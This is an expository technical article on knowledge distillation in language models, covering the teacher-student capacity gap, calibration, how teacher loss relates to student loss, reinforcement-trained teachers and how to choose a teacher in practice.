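Busbridge and colleagues prove that a capacity gap can occur in kernel regression, which builds a function by adding up fixed patterns. In their setup, the teacher can use more of these patterns than the student, and both models have a limit on the total size of the function they learn. They assume unlimited data, so the gap does not come from sampling noise.

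Suppose the true function contains four patterns, each with a strength of 1. The student can represent only the first two. In both the teacher and the student, the squares of the strengths can add up to at most 2.25.

| Patterns the teacher can represent | Strength of each in the teacher | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 2.04 |
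| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.13 |

With two patterns, the teacher stays within its limit and learns both at full strength. To fit a third or fourth, it has to make all of them weaker. Fitting the extra patterns reduces the teacher's total error, but the student can copy only the first two and learns them at the wrong strength.

Without the limit on its size, the teacher would learn all four patterns at full strength, and the student would copy the first two correctly. For language models, the equivalent would be a stronger teacher that is better at predicting hard text but worse at the easier patterns a small student could learn. Busbridge and colleagues don't show that this happens in their language models.

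The second demonstration uses small neural networks. Each input contains eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a marker that points to one of them. If the marked digit is 0, the answer is its position. Otherwise, the answer is the position of another digit with the same value. The first case only requires reading the marker, while the second requires comparing digits.

A student with 256 units in each hidden layer first improved and then got worse as its teacher got wider. The same happened when the researchers kept the teacher at 512 units and gave it more training data, so the teacher's size alone does not explain the reversal. Very small students could not learn the task from any teacher, and large enough students matched their teachers. The reversal appeared only if the task included both easy and hard cases, as the kernel example would suggest.

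### Where students fail to match their teachers

In the language experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student always grew as the teacher improved. To find where the mismatch occurred, Busbridge and colleagues compared the two models' confidence, meaning the probability each gives to its most likely token.

The 198-million-parameter students were well calibrated on real text, but they were less confident than large teachers, and the gap was greatest where the teacher was most confident. Training on more text brought the students closer to their teachers.

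A student can be well calibrated and still less confident than its teacher. After "Marie Curie was born in", a large model may give "Warsaw" almost all the probability. A small model that can predict only that a birthplace comes next has to spread its probability over many cities. Across many biographies, the small model's probabilities can still match how often each city is correct, even though the teacher is more confident about each person's birthplace.

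We should therefore expect this kind of underconfidence from a student that has learned less. It doesn't show that training the student to match the teacher's confident predictions makes it worse at anything else. Cho and Hariharan suspected such a trade-off on ImageNet, where stopping distillation early left students with a lower loss on the true labels. For two of the three teachers, it also left the students' outputs further from the teacher's.

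Matching the teacher more closely doesn't guarantee a better student either. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can get closer to its teacher without reducing its error on the task.

### Whether the teacher's loss is all that matters

Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and amount of training text affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. When they plotted student loss against teacher loss, large teachers trained briefly and small teachers trained for longer fell on the same curve. In 2023, Zhang, Song, Ye and Gao proposed that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues say this is a special case that holds when every teacher's size and amount of training text are balanced to make the best use of compute.

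Lu and Liu found the same pattern on held-out pages from the student's training collection, especially when most of the loss came from soft targets, but on other kinds of text, teachers of different sizes followed separate curves. For example, their 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens predicted text about as well on average as their 8.0-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion, both on the training collection and elsewhere. The two teachers also improved the student about equally on the training collection, but the smaller one improved it more on other text (7.6% compared with 5.4%).

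The results of the two studies agree where both measured the same thing. Busbridge and colleagues measured cross-entropy on held-out text from C4, the dataset they trained their models on. They also checked that scores on standard English benchmarks followed cross-entropy. But most of their models scored close to chance on school mathematics and on a broad test of academic knowledge, so those tests could not reveal differences between teachers.

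A single average also doesn't show where a teacher makes its errors. Lu and Liu suggest that the smaller teachers gave better results on other text because they had trained on more of it and so covered a wider range. This may be right, but the two teachers in the example had the same average performance on other text, so broader coverage would have to help in a way the average doesn't capture. Alternatively, a student may learn more easily from a teacher of its own size.

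Lu and Liu also cite the best mixing weight α as evidence that large teachers can become too strong. For benchmark accuracy, the best α for the 8.0-billion-parameter teacher fell from 1.0 to 0.8 when its training text increased from 100 to 300 billion tokens. But the best α for perplexity on the training collection stayed at 0.8, and the accuracy scores are noisy, so this evidence is weak.

### Teachers trained to solve problems

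A teacher can also be better for some purposes but worse at predicting text. A base model has had only pretraining, so its probabilities are meant to match the text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct or preferred answers. According to Goyal and colleagues, developers have mostly used base models as teachers for distilled pretraining.

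Goyal and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as teachers for a 1-billion-parameter student: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The reinforcement-trained teacher produced the best student. That student did better on mathematics and programming and, to the researchers' surprise, also on general tests such as HellaSwag and factual questions.

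The teacher whose probabilities are closest to the true next-token distribution may not be the best one. Suppose a few web pages give a wrong answer after "7 × 8 =". A teacher with the true distribution gives wrong answers the same small share of probability that they have on the web pages. A teacher trained for correct answers may give nearly all of the probability to "56". Its probabilities describe the web pages less accurately, but they are a better target for a student that will have to do arithmetic.

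The result is compatible with the sampling-noise explanation, which predicts how well the student will model the text. Goyal and colleagues compared task scores, and a student with higher cross-entropy could still score better on those tasks. The tuned teachers had also learned from extra questions, solutions and rewards, so their soft targets gave the student indirect access to information beyond ordinary text.

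Mistral found a similar but narrower effect when pretraining its 3-billion-parameter model. According to *Ministral 3*, a teacher with further training made the student much better at mathematics and code and slightly better at tasks with images, but made almost no difference on tests of knowledge, including TriviaQA. Two groups have therefore found the gain in mathematics and code, but the general gain that surprised Goyal and colleagues may depend on the models or the data.

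### Choosing a teacher in practice

*Ministral 3* also reports a capacity gap. The 24-billion-parameter parent model, Mistral Small 3.1, was a better teacher than the larger and much more capable Mistral Medium 3 in pretraining tests with the 14-billion-parameter student. This held even when the researchers didn't count the larger teacher's extra compute.

However, the comparison favored the smaller teacher because the student was a pruned copy of it. The student kept many of that teacher's weights, so its predictions were probably closer to that teacher's from the beginning. Training a student from random weights would be a fairer test of whether Mistral Medium was too strong.

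Mistral found that the stronger teacher was better in post-training, when the models learned to follow instructions. Versions of Mistral Medium tuned to human preferences also made better teachers than versions trained only on example answers, and this advantage remained after the student had its own preference tuning. So a teacher that is too strong for one stage of training may be the best choice for another.

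The capacity gap may also differ when students train on teacher-written text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have observed the gap in this setting too, but warns that explanations based on soft targets don't carry over directly. A mismatch between teacher and student can come from the teacher's reasoning style, such as how long its solutions are, as well as from its size.

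Developers may be able to choose a teacher for this kind of training by looking at a small sample of each candidate's work. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested a score for how well a teacher's written solutions suit a particular student. The researchers scored 200 solutions from each of six teachers and trained students on data from the teachers that ranked highest. On average, these students did almost as well as students trained on data from the best of the six. A similar test for soft targets would need to measure more than the teacher's loss, at least if the student will be used on text unlike its training data.

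The best teacher can also change from token to token. In *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026), the student writes an answer, and the candidate teachers are copies of the same model with different additional input. At each token, the method first rejects teachers whose corrections go against the majority. It then chooses the remaining teacher whose distribution is furthest from the student's.

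This is the opposite of choosing a teacher that is easy to match. But all the teachers have the same network as the student, so a large difference comes from the text they were given, not from greater capacity. If a small student had a much larger teacher, a large difference could mean either that the student has a lot to learn or that it can't learn what the teacher knows.
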